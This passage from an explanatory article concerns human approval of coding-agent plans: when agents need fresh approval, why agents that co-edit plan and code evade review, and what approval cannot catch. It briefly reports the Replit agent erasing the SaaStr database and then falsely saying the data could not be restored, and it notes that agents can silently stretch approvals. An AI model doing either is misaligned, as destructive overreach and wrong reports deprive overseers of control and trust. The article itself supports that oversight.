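Anthropic recommends updating `plan.md` whenever the implementation departs from it, and suggests a hook to keep the two in step. This keeps the plan accurate, but if the agent changes the code and the plan together, they will match even though nobody approved the new plan. The reviewer should compare the code with the version a person approved, and decide whether to accept each later edit to the plan.

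### When the agent needs fresh approval

Some discoveries during a build invalidate the original approval.

| Event | Example |
|---|---|
| The agent wants to change an approved answer, interface or exclusion | It finds that the search feature uses POST and wants to retry those requests too |
| Code that the design depends on has changed | A colleague makes the calling page try three times, so one click could send 3 × 3 = 9 requests |
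| The job has grown | The person now wants payments to be retried, which requires work on the payment server |
| Someone wants to keep throwaway code | An experiment with retries works, and the team wants to use it |
| The next step goes beyond the build | The code is ready to deploy |

In these cases, UT Austin advises the agent to stop, prepare a new proposal and "never silently stretch the old approval". The agent should report what stopped it, what it found and what it suggests, so the person can review the difference without rereading the whole design.

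Small departures from the approved design shouldn't stop the work, because an agent that needs approval to rename an internal function or split a test file will spend much of its time waiting. But the Superpowers rule stops the coordinating agent only for destructive or irreversible actions, so it would even allow the agent to start retrying POST searches without asking.

A stricter rule would let the agent make only decisions that leave the approved answers, interfaces and exclusions unchanged. For any other decision, the agent would ask the person and continue with tasks that don't depend on the reply.

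### What a sound approval cannot show

A reviewer can follow all of this advice and still approve a design with a serious omission. For example, the corrected retry design doesn't cover the case where an overloaded server specifies how long clients should wait before retrying, perhaps 60 seconds. The client may therefore retry after one second and add to the load, even if the code matches the design and passes every test in it.

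Superpowers had a similar failure in its own tests, where every agent that built from one spec produced the same crash on an input that the spec implied but never named. Plans now include a Review Focus section that lists up to five such inputs or failures, with a test for each. The model that reviews the code also judges unmentioned behaviour by what a reasonable user would expect, and lists anything it left unjudged. These changes will expose some omissions, but somebody still has to think of the missing case.

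Chen and Cheng (2026) explain in *A Design Theory for AI-Assisted Software Development* that software can check whether the program and the tests agree with the spec and with each other, but a person has to judge whether the spec suits the real situation. Their project uses 28 automated gates and about 1,300 generated tests, and still leaves that judgement to people.

Approving a design also doesn't guarantee that the agent will build it. Chen and Cheng point out that a misunderstanding used to leave clues, such as awkward code, but a model can drop a field or reverse a condition in code that reads well. The agent's own report can't rule this out, because it may be wrong. After erasing the SaaStr database, the Replit agent said the data couldn't be restored, but the restore worked. To check the retries, a reviewer can run the finished client against a test server and count the requests.

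When a fault gets through, the team should look at the approved design before changing its process. If the design covered the case that failed and the code departed from it, the team needs to improve how it compares the code with the design after the build. If the design never mentioned the case, the reviewer can add a question about it to the checklist.
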